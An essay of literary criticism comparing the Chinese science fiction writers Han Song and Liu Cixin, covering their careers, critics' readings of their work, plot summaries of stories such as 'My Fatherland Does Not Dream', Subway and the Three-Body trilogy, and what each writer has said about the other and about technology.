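# Han Song and Liu Cixin: dark and optimistic visions of technology in Chinese science fiction

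## The two writers and how critics contrast them

Liu Cixin (born 1963) and Han Song (born 1965) are two of the most important living Chinese science fiction writers. Liu writes about physics, alien civilizations and the fate of the human species. Han writes surreal, often nightmarish stories about ordinary people stuck in subways, hospitals and other big systems. Critics often contrast Liu, as a writer who trusts technology, with Han, as one who fears it. This is partly right, but the critics who have worked out the contrast in detail mostly make narrower claims, and their claims differ.

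### Two careers

Liu grew up in Yangquan, a coal-mining town in Shanxi province, and worked for decades as a computer engineer at the nearby Niangziguan power plant. He told Kun Kun, in *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, that he took up writing in 1989 after he gambled away a month's wages (800 yuan) in one night and wanted a cheaper way to fill his evenings. He approached writing like an engineer. In the early 1990s he wrote a program that represented each civilization in the universe as a point and simulated the evolution of up to 350,000 of them on his 286 computer. He also listed themes that Chinese science fiction lacked, including time travel and the apocalypse. In 1999 he sent five stories to the magazine *Science Fiction World* through two editorial offices, so that they would not all depend on one editor's taste, and the magazine printed all five.

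Liu is famous mainly for the Three-Body trilogy, in which an alien civilization sets out to conquer Earth. *Science Fiction World* serialized the first volume from May to December 2006, and the last came out in 2010, according to the *Liu Cixin* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In 2015 the first volume became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award, the genre's best-known prize.

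Han comes from Chongqing, studied English and journalism at Wuhan University, and went to work for Xinhua, the state news agency. He reports by day and writes fiction between four and six in the morning, and each job influences the other. In The Wire China's *Mingwei Song on the New Wave of Chinese Science Fiction* (2021), Song, a literary scholar at Wellesley College, recalls Han's joke that a reporter sees a great deal he can't put in the news, which Han saves for his stories.

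Many of those stories had trouble reaching readers in mainland China. Kun Kun wrote around 2011 that only 20 percent of Han's work had been published. His first notable success, "Gravestone of the Universe", appeared in a Taiwanese magazine in 1991, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Han Song* reports that mainland readers had to wait another ten years for the collected version, reputedly because of its dark tone. Sources disagree about another story, "My Fatherland Does Not Dream". The Encyclopedia says that a magazine printed it in 2007 and that it was quickly banned. Song dates it to 2002, says that it was never formally published, and worked from a file that Han gave him. Publication later became easier. A Shanghai house published Han's Hospital trilogy between 2016 and 2018, and English translations followed in 2023 and 2024. Still, anyone comparing the two writers can read most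 of Liu's work but only a censored selection of Han's. It isn't obvious which way this biases the comparison, since the censors presumably held back the darkest material.

### Hard, soft and New Wave

Critics most often distinguish the two writers by genre. In hard science fiction, the plot depends on scientific or technical ideas that are worked out consistently. Soft science fiction uses science lightly and concentrates on society, psychology or philosophy. Kun Kun treats Liu as the standard example of hard science fiction and Han as the standard example of soft, though she adds that Han's sense of reality stands out more than his softness. Neither definition requires optimism or pessimism, since a writer can work out a catastrophe as consistently as a triumph.

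Song took the term "New Wave" from the history of British and American science fiction, where it refers to the experimental writing of the 1960s, and applied it to the experimental and often subversive Chinese science fiction written since 1989. From the last years of the Qing dynasty onward, Chinese science fiction was largely utopian and was usually about a strong, modern China of the future. In 1983 the government attacked the genre in its campaign against "spiritual pollution", and nearly all the magazines closed. The genre came back in the late 1990s, largely through the internet, but by then its earlier confidence had gone. Song dates the change to 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests and their suppression. He names as the first New Wave work an early novel by Liu, *China 2185*, in which a programmer revives Mao's mind as software. No publisher has brought it out as a book.

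On Song's account, then, the supposed optimist founded the subversive movement. Other Chinese critics call Liu a "neo-classicist", meaning that he returns to the concerns of the American Golden Age, the magazine science fiction of the 1940s with its engineers and space adventures. Song (2015) argues against this in *After 1989*, saying that Liu has outgrown the old plot of adventure and conquest, and that his style is uncanny as well as grand, full of "posthuman" beings, which descend from humans but are no longer human in the usual sense. The label affects how Liu compares with Han, because a classicist Liu would stand on the opposite side of a divide from him, whereas on Song's reading both writers left the same official utopia and went in different directions.

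Critics also group the two men with Wang Jinkang (born 1948), a retired engineer, as the "Big Three" or the "three generals", a grouping based on stature more than style. The World of Chinese's *The 3 Generals of Chinese Sci-Fi* (2012) profiles the three side by side and includes remarks by Liu and Han that don't fit the usual contrast well. Liu said that if he met aliens he would say nothing and keep his distance, for everyone's safety, while Han said he would talk to them and would like to ask what the universe is.

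### What the critics contrast

In a 2013 essay, Jia Liyuan contrasts the two writers by what each does with the Chinese past. Jia argues that Liu inspires a passion for truth and progress, while Han inherits the criticism of the nation that began with Lu Xun. Lu Xun (1881–1936) is the central figure of the May Fourth tradition, the critical, enlightening current in Chinese writing that began around 1919. In his most famous story, "A Madman's Diary", a man becomes convinced that everyone around him wants to eat him, and finds the words "eat people" hidden between the lines of the Confucian classics.

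The claim about Han is easy to support. The critic Song sees Lu Xun's plot in Han's work a century later, with a lone, apparently mad observer who sees through the society around him. Han even rewrites Lu Xun's lines. "A Madman's Diary" ends with a plea to save the children, while in Han's book *Subway* a dying man begs the children to save him, and they laugh. The claim about Liu is weaker as a contrast, because Lu Xun promoted science fiction in the hope that it would teach Chinese readers to reason scientifically. Liu, as a writer who inspires a passion for truth, could also claim him as an ancestor.

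Jia himself writes science fiction, under the pen name Fei Dao, and Kun Kun, who met him in Han's company, calls him the "younger version of Han Song". In 2010 he and Han were the two science fiction writers at a conference in Shanghai on the decade's literature, where Jia compared the genre to a lonely hidden army waiting to ambush the mainstream. Song credits their talks as one of the two events that turned him to the subject. These ties don't make Jia wrong, and he probably knows Han's work as well as anyone does. But the members of this small circle had a reason to present Han as the heir of China's greatest modern writer, because it made a marginal genre respectable.

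Song (2016) offers the most fully argued contrast. In *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the 'Invisible'"), Song starts from the idea that both writers show readers things they cannot otherwise see. Han shows the reality of power. In "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", for instance, the state uses the evening news to beam out microwaves that make citizens work in their sleep. Liu shows the hidden dimensions of the universe. Han therefore reflects mainly on society and on technologies of power, meaning the techniques by which a state manages what people do and perceive, while Liu is more interested in technology itself.

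Liu changes a law of physics, or supposes an unusual world, and works out in exact detail what would follow. He aims to confront readers with something too vast for the mind to take in, and to give them the awe that philosophers call the sublime. Song finds most of these stories somewhat indifferent to politics, and sees in them a search for a technological utopia that later humans or posthumans might reach. Han does nearly the opposite. Song borrows an idea from the theorist Seo-Young Chu, who holds that science fiction is an intensified realism that takes real things that are hard to represent and treats the metaphors for them as literally true. Han, for example, makes the metaphor of a sleepwalking nation literal by having microwaves cause the sleepwalking. On this reading, his technology very often represents something that already exists.

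If that's correct, Han is pessimistic about power rather than about technology itself, which is how power gets into people's heads. Song also sees Han as more than a political satirist. He thinks that in *Subway* Han goes beyond criticism of China and arrives at sheer emptiness, a world whose truth nobody can find because there may be nothing there. In *Fear of Seeing*, which shares its title with a story by Han, Song (2023) later extended the idea of the invisible to recent Chinese science fiction as a whole.

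Song also makes the strongest case against seeing Liu as an optimist. In the trilogy, Liu asks whether morality can survive in a universe where each civilization hides from the others and destroys any that it finds, because none can trust another (his "dark forest theory"). His answer is mostly no. Song calls the result "the darkest possible dystopian novel" and calls Liu "a disbeliever in optimism". His best evidence is how the two writers treat cannibalism. In Han's fiction, as in Lu Xun's, it stands for social evil. In Liu's, the crews of starships that have fled the solar system eat the dead to avoid starving, and he lets his characters defend this as necessary for survival. A reader could reasonably find Liu's attitude more chilling than Han's.

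"Darkest possible" probably goes too far. Song relies there on Liu's remark that the trilogy shows the worst of all possible universes, but a terrible setting doesn't make a book hopeless. Song more or less concedes this. He points to Cheng Xin, who acts out of compassion at the worst possible moments and is still alive at the end of the universe, and to the tiny living ecosystem she leaves behind. He sees "a light of utopian vision" above all the darkness, though this hope is not for humans in particular.

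Wang Jinkang asks a different question altogether, which is how much science a story has in its bones. Wang (2023), in *以润物细无声方式浇灌科学之树* ("Watering the Tree of Science as Silently as Rain"), describes science fiction as a fuzzy set, in which works belong to a greater or lesser degree, with "core" science fiction at the center. Core works have these features:

- The scientific ideas are themselves a source of beauty.
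- A scientific and rational spirit runs through the whole work, even where the events are fantastic.
- The author uses devices peculiar to the genre, such as taking all of humanity as the hero, and gets the science basically right.

Wang puts most of Liu's work and most of his own inside the core. He puts most of Han's outside because it leans toward the humanities. Wang insists that this is no ranking, and he places *1984* and *Slaughterhouse-Five* outside as well. However, he then says that the genre needs at least a small group of excellent core works as its skeleton, or it will dissolve into other kinds of literature and lose its reason to exist. This comes fairly close to a ranking, because it seems to make work like Liu's and Wang's essential to science fiction, but not work like Han's.

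Wang says, almost in passing, that core science fiction is often better suited than other kinds to showing how technology alienates people from their own humanity. He also thinks its writers need a burning faith in science, and that even their criticisms of science rest on that faith. Hard science fiction is therefore not necessarily optimistic, since a writer may believe in science as a way of finding things out and still expect its products to deform us.

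The Covid-19 pandemic let critics compare what the writers said about a single real event. In *Pandemic and the (Fanta)scientific*, an essay for the MCLC Resource Center, a site on modern Chinese culture, Cigarini (2020) found that the writers' statements mainly took one of two positions. The first treated science as a weapon against the virus and a source of national confidence, which partly matched the Communist Party's story of a war on the disease, while the second doubted official versions of reality. She places Liu nearer the first. He warned that artificial viruses could one day threaten the whole world, but he was confident that decisive measures would defeat epidemics like this one, and he recalled that the Black Death had helped to bring about the Renaissance. Cigarini calls his attitude "tendentially optimistic".

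Han is Cigarini's main example of the critical voice. He had covered SARS and swine flu as a reporter, and he described the new disease as a joint product of industrialization, urbanization and globalization. He indirectly criticized the mayor of Wuhan for missing the early signs, and he called tolerance and free expression basic conditions for any society's progress. Yet he also said that science was important to ending the pandemic, and that scientific progress could help humanity survive and pursue a better world. He wanted a scientific rationality that doesn't blindly obey authority. Cigarini uses the term "science-fictional optimism" for his hope that stories about disaster might help prevent one. She says that both sides of the pattern coexist in individual writers.

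These were public remarks by people in China a few months into a national emergency, and Cigarini suspects that some of them held back to avoid drawing attention, so the remarks are weak evidence of what anybody privately believed. They do show that when Han criticized the handling of the epidemic, he aimed mainly at the people in charge. He also had reservations about science. He wanted humanist ideas to spread so that people would not become pawns of scientific knowledge, and he wanted society to monitor technology's effects on it, for instance on basic rights in the age of Big Data.

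### Three questions inside "optimistic"

Critics of Western science fiction had a similar argument decades ago, over whether the genre should be optimistic and who was to blame for its pessimism. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Optimism and Pessimism* concludes that sorting stories into these two categories is too imprecise to be of much use. Its example is the American writer Clifford Simak, who fits both categories because his plots tend to end in harmony between technology and nature, but his tone is elegiac.

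When applied to Liu and Han, the word "optimistic" conflates at least three questions: whether technology works, whether humans survive, and whether the outcome is good. A yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to the others, though people tend to assume it does. A technological optimist, in the sense of someone confident that technology can solve the largest problems, need not believe that humans will be around afterwards or will have behaved well.

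The critics disagree less than they seem to when the three questions are considered separately. When Cigarini finds Liu inclined to optimism, she is reporting that he answers yes to all three about one disease: science can beat it, people will survive, and society may come out better. When the critic Song finds Liu dark, he is describing a fictional universe in which technology works superbly, a handful of humans survive to the end, and decency gets most humans killed. Wang's distinction between core and other science fiction doesn't answer any of the three questions.

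Han is the more surprising case because his fiction can be dark even when the machines work. The microwaves in "My Fatherland Does Not Dream" do exactly what the state built them to do. The economy grows, the citizens stay alive, and in the morning they feel tired and remember nothing. On the first two questions, the story is about as positive as anything in Liu, and all of its horror concerns the third.

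## How technology works in their stories

### Sleepwalking for growth

In "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", an ordinary Beijing employee named Xiao Ji wakes up exhausted every morning and doesn't know why. His colleagues are just as tired, and doctors hand out a new pill that keeps everyone alert until evening. He finds difficult work finished on his desk and can't remember doing it. At home, his wardrobe fills with clothes he never knowingly bought, his savings disappear, and his wife decides he has a mistress. Then an American spy gives him a device that keeps him awake, and at nine at night he sees his neighbours file out of the building with blank eyes, climb into black company buses and go back to work.

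Sources date the story to 2002, 2003 or 2007. Aloisio (2016) translated it into French in *Ma Patrie ne rêve pas*. Han told Aloisio that nobody could have published the original openly because it satirized the country, so a magazine printing in 2007 is unlikely.

Accounts of the mechanism differ too. In Song's account, the television news carries the signals. The spy in Aloisio's text thinks the government has probably put a microwave generator in every neighbourhood and also uses the two big mobile phone networks. He admits that American scientists still don't understand how the signals make people do particular jobs. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes a state that drugs its citizens, but in the French text the pill only gets them through the next day. Perhaps more than one version is in circulation. Han doesn't work out the physics, and most of the explanation comes from a spy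 who is partly guessing.

Han works out the economics much more carefully. Growth has slowed, so the government decides that everyone must work and shop twice as much. Deflation ends, exports rise and the stock market soars as a result. State factories that make unsellable goods by day make good ones by night, and universities get through a four-year degree in two. Nobody pays the sleepwalkers for the extra shift. Prisoners clear nuclear waste in their sleep and die without knowing how. Unemployed workers in red armbands beat sleeping dissidents to death, and when they kill too many, the police arrest them and shoot some of them. Every night a car takes Xiao Ji's wife, asleep, to a hotel, where a senior leader who is wide awake rapes her.

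Xiao Ji eventually points a gun at this leader, who argues that China has lagged behind the West for too long and that nobody has found a better method. The government knows about the side effects and is considering rotating shifts and a four-day week. It also plans trials in the United States and Japan, without telling their leaders for now. Xiao Ji objects that nobody discussed any of this with the public. The leader apologizes for what happened to the wife, which he calls an accident, and carries on. Xiao Ji catches himself nodding, and later drops the gun. The leader lets the couple go, and Xiao Ji drives off toward a place where people neither dream nor sleepwalk because they never wake up, which almost certainly means death.

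Han doesn't make the American spy a liberator either. The spy has put cameras in the hotel room and is visibly pleased with what they show. His network has woken about six hundred people in Beijing, and the security services round them up. Xiao Ji can't decide whether he was better off not knowing.

### A train without stations

Xiao Ji finds out who is in charge in "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", but nobody really does in *Subway* (2010). *A Topology of Hope* (Song 2021) groups *Subway* with two later Han novels about railways, and describes how vehicles in this fiction speed up until they are out of control while the people degenerate.

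*Subway* consists of five linked novellas. In the first, a civil servant called Lao Wang takes the last train home, but the train no longer reaches any stations. The other passengers look asleep or dead, and when he tries to shake one of them, his hand goes through the body. He watches small porters pack the sleepers into glass jars and carry them down the tunnel. He gets back to the surface, but nobody believes him, and he later ends up in a jar too.

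In the second novella, passengers crammed into another endless train turn into new species. They finally reach a platform several light years away, but it is an illusion produced by some indescribable brain. In the third, investigators enter the ruined tunnels and learn, more or less, that the accident was part of an experiment in "cosmicization", which is like globalization on the scale of the universe. The government, which is really an interplanetary corporation, runs the experiment. In the fourth, posthuman survivors try to climb back to the surface and find that evolved rats have already reached it. In the last, human descendants living on an asteroid send a boy and a girl to Earth to find out why civilization died, and the boy discovers that nothing exists.

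Han took the setting from real history. Song points out that work on the Beijing subway began around the time of the Cultural Revolution, and that the tunnels were also military shelters against nuclear war. An early line ran in a loop, so a train on it could in theory go round forever. Later, railways became a symbol of China's speed, and Han remarks in his preface that the people who built the Great Wall have now built one of the world's leading rail networks. Huang (2024), in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, reads the lost train as an attack on the official story of unceasing progress. That reading fits the first two novellas very well but the last one less well, because by then no nation is left to make progress.

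Machines do work in *Subway*, though imperfectly. In the third novella, tiny flying cameras feed the computers of a market research firm, and health companies have bought up frequencies of light to treat impotence. Oil is so scarce that cars run on coal stoves on their back seats. The stoves emit sulphur dioxide, and rich people have artificial gills implanted in their cheeks to filter the air. Han seems to be joking that some of these inventions deal with damage that others cause, and that somebody makes money each time.

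"Fear of Seeing" (2002) shows that Han is more than a critic of governments and companies. A baby is born with ten eyes on its forehead, and a scientist connects its brain to a screen so that the parents can see what it sees. They expect to see their own bedroom, but the screen shows a grey fog. After long study, the scientist concludes that the fog is what the world actually looks like. The parents start to wonder who produces the ordinary picture of their flat, furniture and jobs. The question sounds political, and Song allows for that reading. But nobody in the story misuses the scientist's equipment, and what it reveals is terrifying even though it works as it should.

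### A planet with engines

The most famous vehicle in Liu's fiction is the Earth, which humanity sets out to move to another star in "The Wandering Earth" (2000). Scientists discover that within about four centuries the Sun will destroy the planet in a helium flash, a runaway burst of fusion in its core. A world government builds twelve thousand fusion engines, each taller than Mount Everest, that use rock as fuel. The engines first stop the Earth's rotation, then push the planet out of the solar system toward Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, and finally slow it down so it can orbit that star. The trip will take 2,500 years, or about a hundred generations.

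The engines work, but the project does enormous harm. Floods drown many of the great cities, and people move underground. When magma breaks into the narrator's underground city, the authorities evacuate people in order of age, youngest first, and his mother dies waiting. People also stop caring much about anything unrelated to survival. When the narrator's father says that he has fallen in love with someone else and will live with her for a while, his wife barely reacts. Liu's story is a pretty clear case of technological alienation, if the term means that people lose part of their humanity to the systems they live in.

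Later, a rumour spreads that the Sun hasn't changed and that the government invented the danger. Rebels win a civil war and leave some five thousand loyalists to freeze on the ice, with the heating units removed from their protective suits. The Sun explodes almost immediately afterwards.

Han's train and Liu's planet are alike in that nobody can get off and most passengers will die on the way. Liu's passengers know the destination, the timetable and the reason for the trip, which Lao Wang never learns. However, most of them have to take the reason on trust, and the plot depends on what happens when they stop trusting it.

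Liu's world government could make much of the same speech that Han's leader makes to Xiao Ji, since both claim that an emergency leaves no choice. The main difference is that Liu's government faces a dying star, while Han's leader is trying to meet a growth target. Liu makes the experts right and the doubters murderers, so a reader who distrusts governments may feel that he has slanted the story in the government's favor. Han slants his story against the leader, though less completely, since the leader does deliver the growth.

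### Happy successors

In "The Micro-Era" (1999), Liu solves a similar problem by shrinking people. An astronaut returns to Earth 25,000 years in the future, after a long and failed search for another habitable planet. The Sun has scorched the Earth and killed everyone of normal size, but genetic engineers had shrunk some humans to about a trillionth of that size, small enough to survive. Their descendants live in cities the size of a drop of water and have built a monument, about as heavy as a hair, to the old humanity.

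They never grow up, and they are happy. Their leader is a girl who won the election because she is pretty and cheerful. She tells the astronaut that sadness now exists only in museums. She cries when she sees the astronaut's sadness, but mostly finds the tragic old world thrilling. He carries human genes in his ship and could use them to bring back people like himself. After a second's hesitation, he vaporizes the genes so that the tiny people can go on without that burden.

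The technology has worked, and something descended from humans survives, but it is much harder to say whether the outcome is good. Song asks whether this future is a blessing or a betrayal for anyone who remembers China's recent history, since the paradise depends on forgetting everything before it. He connects the story to a China after 1989 in which economic growth made forgetting acceptable.

"The Micro-Era" surprisingly resembles "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", where people also get a brighter future and lose their memory. Nobody exploits the tiny people, though, and their happiness isn't a trick. Still, the astronaut makes an irreversible choice for his whole species without asking anybody, and Liu seems to admire him for it. He has no public left to consult, but otherwise Xiao Ji's complaint that nobody discussed it with the public would apply here too.

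### The dark forest, step by step

The Three-Body trilogy starts with an act of trust. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist, lost her faith in humanity when Red Guards attacked her father. She picks up a message from Trisolaris, a planet that moves unpredictably among three suns. The sender is a pacifist who warns her not to answer, because an answer would let his people find and conquer Earth. She invites them anyway, hoping they are morally better than humans. They send a fleet and two proton-sized devices that spy on humanity and sabotage its physics experiments.

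In the second volume, *The Dark Forest*, Ye gives a sociologist named Luo Ji two axioms and two further ideas. He eventually works out what follows from them:

1. Survival is the first need of every civilization.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they are potential rivals.
3. A civilization that discovers another can't tell whether it is peaceful. Even if both are peaceful, neither can be sure that the other believes this, or that the other believes that it believes this, and so on. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion. People on Earth can often break it by talking, but across light years and between different species, talk is too slow and too hard to trust.
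4. A weak civilization isn't safe to ignore. It may go through a "technological explosion" and overtake its neighbour within a few centuries, which is a short time compared with the time it takes to cross space.
5. The safest policy is therefore to hide, and to destroy anyone you find.

Luo Ji's reasoning amounts to striking first if *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that a neighbour will one day destroy you, *L* is what you would lose, and *c* is what you would give up to destroy the neighbour first. For Luo Ji, *L* is everything, the chain of suspicion keeps *p* above zero, and an advanced civilization can destroy a star with little effort, so striking first is nearly always the better choice.

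Part *c* is probably the weakest. A strike might reveal the attacker's position or miss a colony that then takes revenge, so staying quiet could be safer. Liu gets around this by giving advanced civilizations weapons that take few resources to use and are hard to trace. He also has to assume that civilizations never stop growing. Nobody can check these assumptions against the real universe, but within the novel they are consistent with one another. Song sees human politics in the theory and describes it as a mix of social Darwinism and the Maoist mandate for self-defence and striking first.

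Luo Ji tests the theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and somebody destroys the star. He then threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would expose Earth as well. The two species can't trust each other, but they live in peace for about sixty years because someone is ready to carry out the threat and kill both. Human civilization flourishes during this time.

Then the public chooses the compassionate Cheng Xin to take over the broadcast switch. The Trisolarans attack within minutes, and she can't bring herself to press it. A human starship beyond the Trisolarans' reach later sends the broadcast anyway, leaving both worlds to wait for an attack by an unknown civilization.

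### The solar system goes flat

In Liu's *Death's End*, the solar system is attacked with a "dual-vector foil", a weapon that looks like a slip of paper. It collapses the space around it from three dimensions to two, and the collapse spreads until it has flattened the planets and the Sun. Humanity has built cities behind the giant planets to shield them in case someone blows up the Sun, but the planets can't protect them from the foil.

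Liu describes the end of the world in precise technical detail. Every atom falls to its own place on the plane without overlapping any other, so the inside of each object is visible beside its outside. Flattened water forms snowflakes as big as the Moon, and a few survivors watch from Pluto. Song considers this the most wondrous scene in the trilogy. The scene helps explain why readers see Liu as a writer in love with science, even though it depicts the death of nearly everyone.

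Only a light-speed ship can escape the collapse. Engineers were developing such ships until the government banned them, and when the researchers took up arms to continue, Cheng Xin told them to surrender. She and a companion escape in the only light-speed ship in the solar system. This is the best evidence in the trilogy for calling Liu a technological optimist. The technology would have worked, and people died because others, for decent reasons, stopped its development. The rebels in "The Wandering Earth" likewise nearly ruin a sound plan.

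But the trilogy also has a much darker view of technology. The survivors learn that the universe began as a kind of timeless paradise with ten dimensions. Intelligent beings turned the laws of physics into weapons and destroyed one dimension after another to kill their rivals. The space that humans think of as natural is, in Song's words, the ruins of an ancient cosmic war. Song notes that even the attackers become victims, since they have to live in the flattened universe too. The most advanced science in Liu's work wrecks the universe, which is damage on a larger scale than anything in Han's "My Fatherland Does Not Dream."

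### Who gets an explanation, and who gets a say

The two writers differ most clearly in how they explain things. Suoranta, in *I hope they really evolve into a different species from us*, draws on the critic Li Guangyi's point that Han fills his stories with mysterious images and either leaves them unexplained or offers several explanations without settling on one. In Han's story "Submarines" (2014), migrant workers live in homemade submarines in the filthy Yangtze, and their children have adapted to life under water. City residents trade rumours about how this happened. One night the submarines burn while the residents watch. Nobody ever finds out how the children adapted or what caused the fire.

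Liu's characters usually do find out how things work. Huang observes that in the trilogy, science and mathematics are the shared language through which humans can understand aliens, while art and moral rules remain merely human. But Liu never describes what a Trisolaran looks like, and Huang thinks he keeps his aliens alien partly by withholding such details. Knowledge also doesn't save many people. Luo Ji understands exactly why the universe is deadly, and he still dies when the solar system collapses.

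The scale of a story affects how much a single person counts in it. The spy in Han's "My Fatherland Does Not Dream" tells Xiao Ji that the abuse of his wife is only a small interlude and that the main theme is the national economy. Xiao Ji thinks that she is part of the main theme, a screw that keeps the machine running. Liu isn't indifferent to individuals, but he usually writes from the perspective of the collective effort. In "The Wandering Earth," which is about a journey of 2,500 years, he gives the death of the narrator's mother very little space, whereas Han would probably have made it the whole story.

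Liu often gives the decisive choice about a technology to one identifiable character, such as Luo Ji, Cheng Xin or the astronaut. Han hides that choice within a committee or a corporation posing as a government, or leaves it unclear whether anyone is in control. Liu's foil and Han's microwaves both work perfectly, and the harm comes from what their owners want.

A better test might be whether more technology would have helped the people it affects. In the trilogy it often would have, since a fleet of light-speed ships could have carried many people out of the solar system. In "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", a better transmitter would only produce more sleepwalkers, and the drug the leader's scientists are developing to abolish sleep would free up the rest of the night for work. The spy's device wakes people up but gives them no power over those who run the program. The test doesn't work for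 *Subway*, because Lao Wang never learns enough about the train to know what a better one would be.

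## What the two have said about each other and about technology

Han has commented on Liu's work for more than twenty years, and his view of it has changed. Liu has said much less about Han in public, and his best-known remark about him is a blurb.

### Han on Liu

In 2004, two years before the first Three-Body volume, Han published an essay, "Why Do I Admire Liu Cixin?" In 工程实践主义 ("Engineering Practicism"), Yin Beizhi and Wang Zhuoran (2023) quote his view in that essay that Liu's stories have a strong flavor of technology but are metaphysical at their core. Han presumably meant that Liu uses technology to ask what the universe ultimately is. Liu would probably have taken this as praise. He told Kun Kun's readers that the most neglected of the themes he found missing from Chinese science fiction was "ultimate thinking", meaning philosophical questions about nature and the universe.

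In 2013 the American journal *Science Fiction Studies* ran a special issue on China, and Han contributed *Chinese Science Fiction: A Response to Modernization*. He called Liu the most prominent and popular writer of the genre's revival. He then said that a number of writers were less optimistic, and described his own *Subway* as a picture of no way out. Han comes close to stating the usual contrast between Liu and himself. But he was introducing a national genre to foreigners in a few pages, which encourages neat contrasts, and "less optimistic" does not specify what Liu is supposed to be optimistic about.

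Han's next comment, which is harder to interpret, comes from his essay 站在新起點上的「中托邦」 ("'Sino-topia' at a New Starting Point"), published in a Hong Kong journal in December 2022. He probably wrote it about a year earlier, since he mentions the pianist Li Yundi's arrest in October 2021 as current news. Han recalls a dinner in Beijing in January 2011, where the Australian China scholar Mark Harrison asked a group of science fiction writers what Chinese science fiction was for, a question Han found hard to answer. The writers told Harrison about Liu, among others, and about stories in which China dominates the world. Harrison suggested adding "Sino-topia" to utopia and dystopia.

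Han credits the Communist Party with the boom in science fiction. Without Deng Xiaoping and the reform era, he writes, there would be neither *Three-Body* nor himself. He remembers going hungry as a child, and asks why people without enough to eat would bother to imagine the future. As a senior editor at the state news agency, Han has obvious reasons to thank the Party. He may also be partly ironic, because he goes on to describe officials crowding into science fiction conventions, and wonders whether the genre will turn vulgar or fall silent. His point about hunger is plausible either way, and if he is right, both writers are products of China's modernization, regardless of their views on it.

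Han then asks which stories best describe Sino-topia. One candidate is *Three-Body*, which he sums up as a catastrophe that starts in ultra-left China, meaning the China of the Cultural Revolution, and sweeps the whole universe. He thus treats the Cultural Revolution as the source of the disaster. Liu explained the setting differently to Okuma (2021) in *Humanity, Crisis, and Changes*, saying he had searched modern Chinese history for something that could make a person lose all hope in humanity. For him, then, the Cultural Revolution supplied a motive for one character.

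Han's summary is exaggerated. Ye Wenjie's message eventually leads to the destruction of two solar systems, but the wars that ruined the universe are far older than humanity. Han turns a story about the cosmos into one mostly about China, as he tends to do in his own fiction.

### Liu on Han

Liu has called his own science fiction two-dimensional and Han's three-dimensional. If Chinese science fiction is a pyramid, he said, the two-dimensional kind is the foundation and Han's kind is "the pinnacle". The comparison appears among the endorsements for the English translation of Han's novel *Hospital*. The newsletter Pekingnology reprinted it in 2023 without giving a date or original occasion.

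Liu's praise may be exaggerated, since it was a blurb that helped to sell a book, but he could have praised Han without ranking himself lower. He doesn't explain what the extra dimension is, though politics and psychology are reasonable guesses. The pyramid also gives Liu's work an important role, since the top can't stand without the base. Wang Jinkang gave core science fiction a similar role, but excluded most of Han's work from that category. Liu's remark is not about optimism or pessimism.

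### The stars and the unsolved problems

Liu also wrote for the 2013 special issue. In *Beyond Narcissism*, he says that he was not interested in human society, and he faults literature for being self-absorbed because it is nearly always about people, who occupy a tiny part of the universe. Song quotes his memory of finishing Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* and going outside to look at the night sky. Everything around him seemed to vanish, and the ground seemed to become an endless smooth plane on which he stood alone, facing a mystery too large for the human mind. He compared the experience to leaving a pond and seeing the sea.

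The past tense in "was not interested" matters because Liu's writing later changed. In a 2010 Chinese essay that shares passages with *Beyond Narcissism*, he looks back over his first decade as a writer and says that two early stories tried to free the beauty of science from its equations. He later decided that they contained nothing except the idea. He then began to write about people and nature, and he considers the stories from that period his most successful. Yin and Wang think he was partly trying to meet his readers halfway. They add that he later turned to "social experiments", in which he puts a whole society under extreme conditions and works out what it would do. But Liu says the stories closest to his deeper self are an earlier series about aliens who make art on a cosmic scale. In one of these, an alien artist uses up all the water in Earth's oceans to make a ring of ice around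 the planet.

Liu's lack of interest in society was never complete. Song reports that Liu traced his novel *Supernova Era* to a nightmare he had in a Beijing hotel on the night of June 3, 1989, as the army moved against the Tiananmen protesters. He dreamed of marching children, gleaming bayonets and a dying sun.

In his "Imagination Manifesto", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates to 1999, Han calls for science fiction to return from alien worlds to China's unsolved problems. The Encyclopedia describes the book as a polemic against a suffocating, repressive country. In it, Han warns that the People's Republic "will not produce a Bill Gates" unless the public accepts imaginative fiction.

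Han's complaint about a shortage of Bill Gateses suggests that he doesn't simply fear technology. Song quotes nearly the same complaint from Han's afterword to a 2012 collection. China had become the world's second-largest economy, largely through cheap labor, Han wrote, but it had no Stephen Hawking or Steve Jobs. He wondered whether this had something to do with science fiction. He seems to want Chinese people to invent more, and he blames a society that discourages them from imagining things.

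Han's 2013 essay is much darker. He calls science and modernization "alien entities" in Chinese culture. He writes that people who accept them turn themselves into monsters, and he sees no other way for China to get along with Western ideas of progress. This counts against the view that Han is pessimistic only about power, because in his account accepting modernization is enough to make people monsters, even if no government abuses a technology.

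The two positions are compatible, though, because China may need modern technology and still suffer from the change it brings. Han has long linked science fiction to that change. He told Blair (2017), in *The force behind an ascending star*, that when science fiction first reached China, it reflected Chinese society and its modernization.

Han set out his views on technology at greater length in January 2022, in a speech at an event on technology for good held by the internet company Tencent. Pekingnology published the speech in English. The first half sounds like something Liu might say. Han says that science fiction creates new ideas and wonders, and opens up worlds in which people are free of the ordinary limits of time and space. He quotes Clarke on the beauty of the universe as a reason to leave Earth, and proposes that technologists set up two laboratories, one for technology and one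 for ideas.

In the second half, he lists five reasons for caution:

- **Delay:** Inventions often arrive much later than people expect, and meanwhile most people still need basic necessities more than new gadgets.
- **Uncertainty:** A small malfunction can bring down a whole system.
- **Incompleteness:** Even with enormous amounts of data, people know far less than they don't know.
- **Fragility:** Nothing is invincible, and Han cites *The Three-Body Problem* for this point.
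- **Transience:** New technologies soon become obsolete, so dealing with their aftereffects can matter more than creating the next one.

Han concludes that going slowly, or doing nothing, is sometimes the kind choice. He also says that people with more information may become more vulnerable, because others will see them as a threat. He therefore thinks people should build a "chain of trust". This looks like a reply to Liu's chain of suspicion, though Han doesn't say so. He was speaking to a technology company, so he may have been politer about its products than he would be elsewhere. He still tells his hosts that technology is becoming a form of life that can escape human control.

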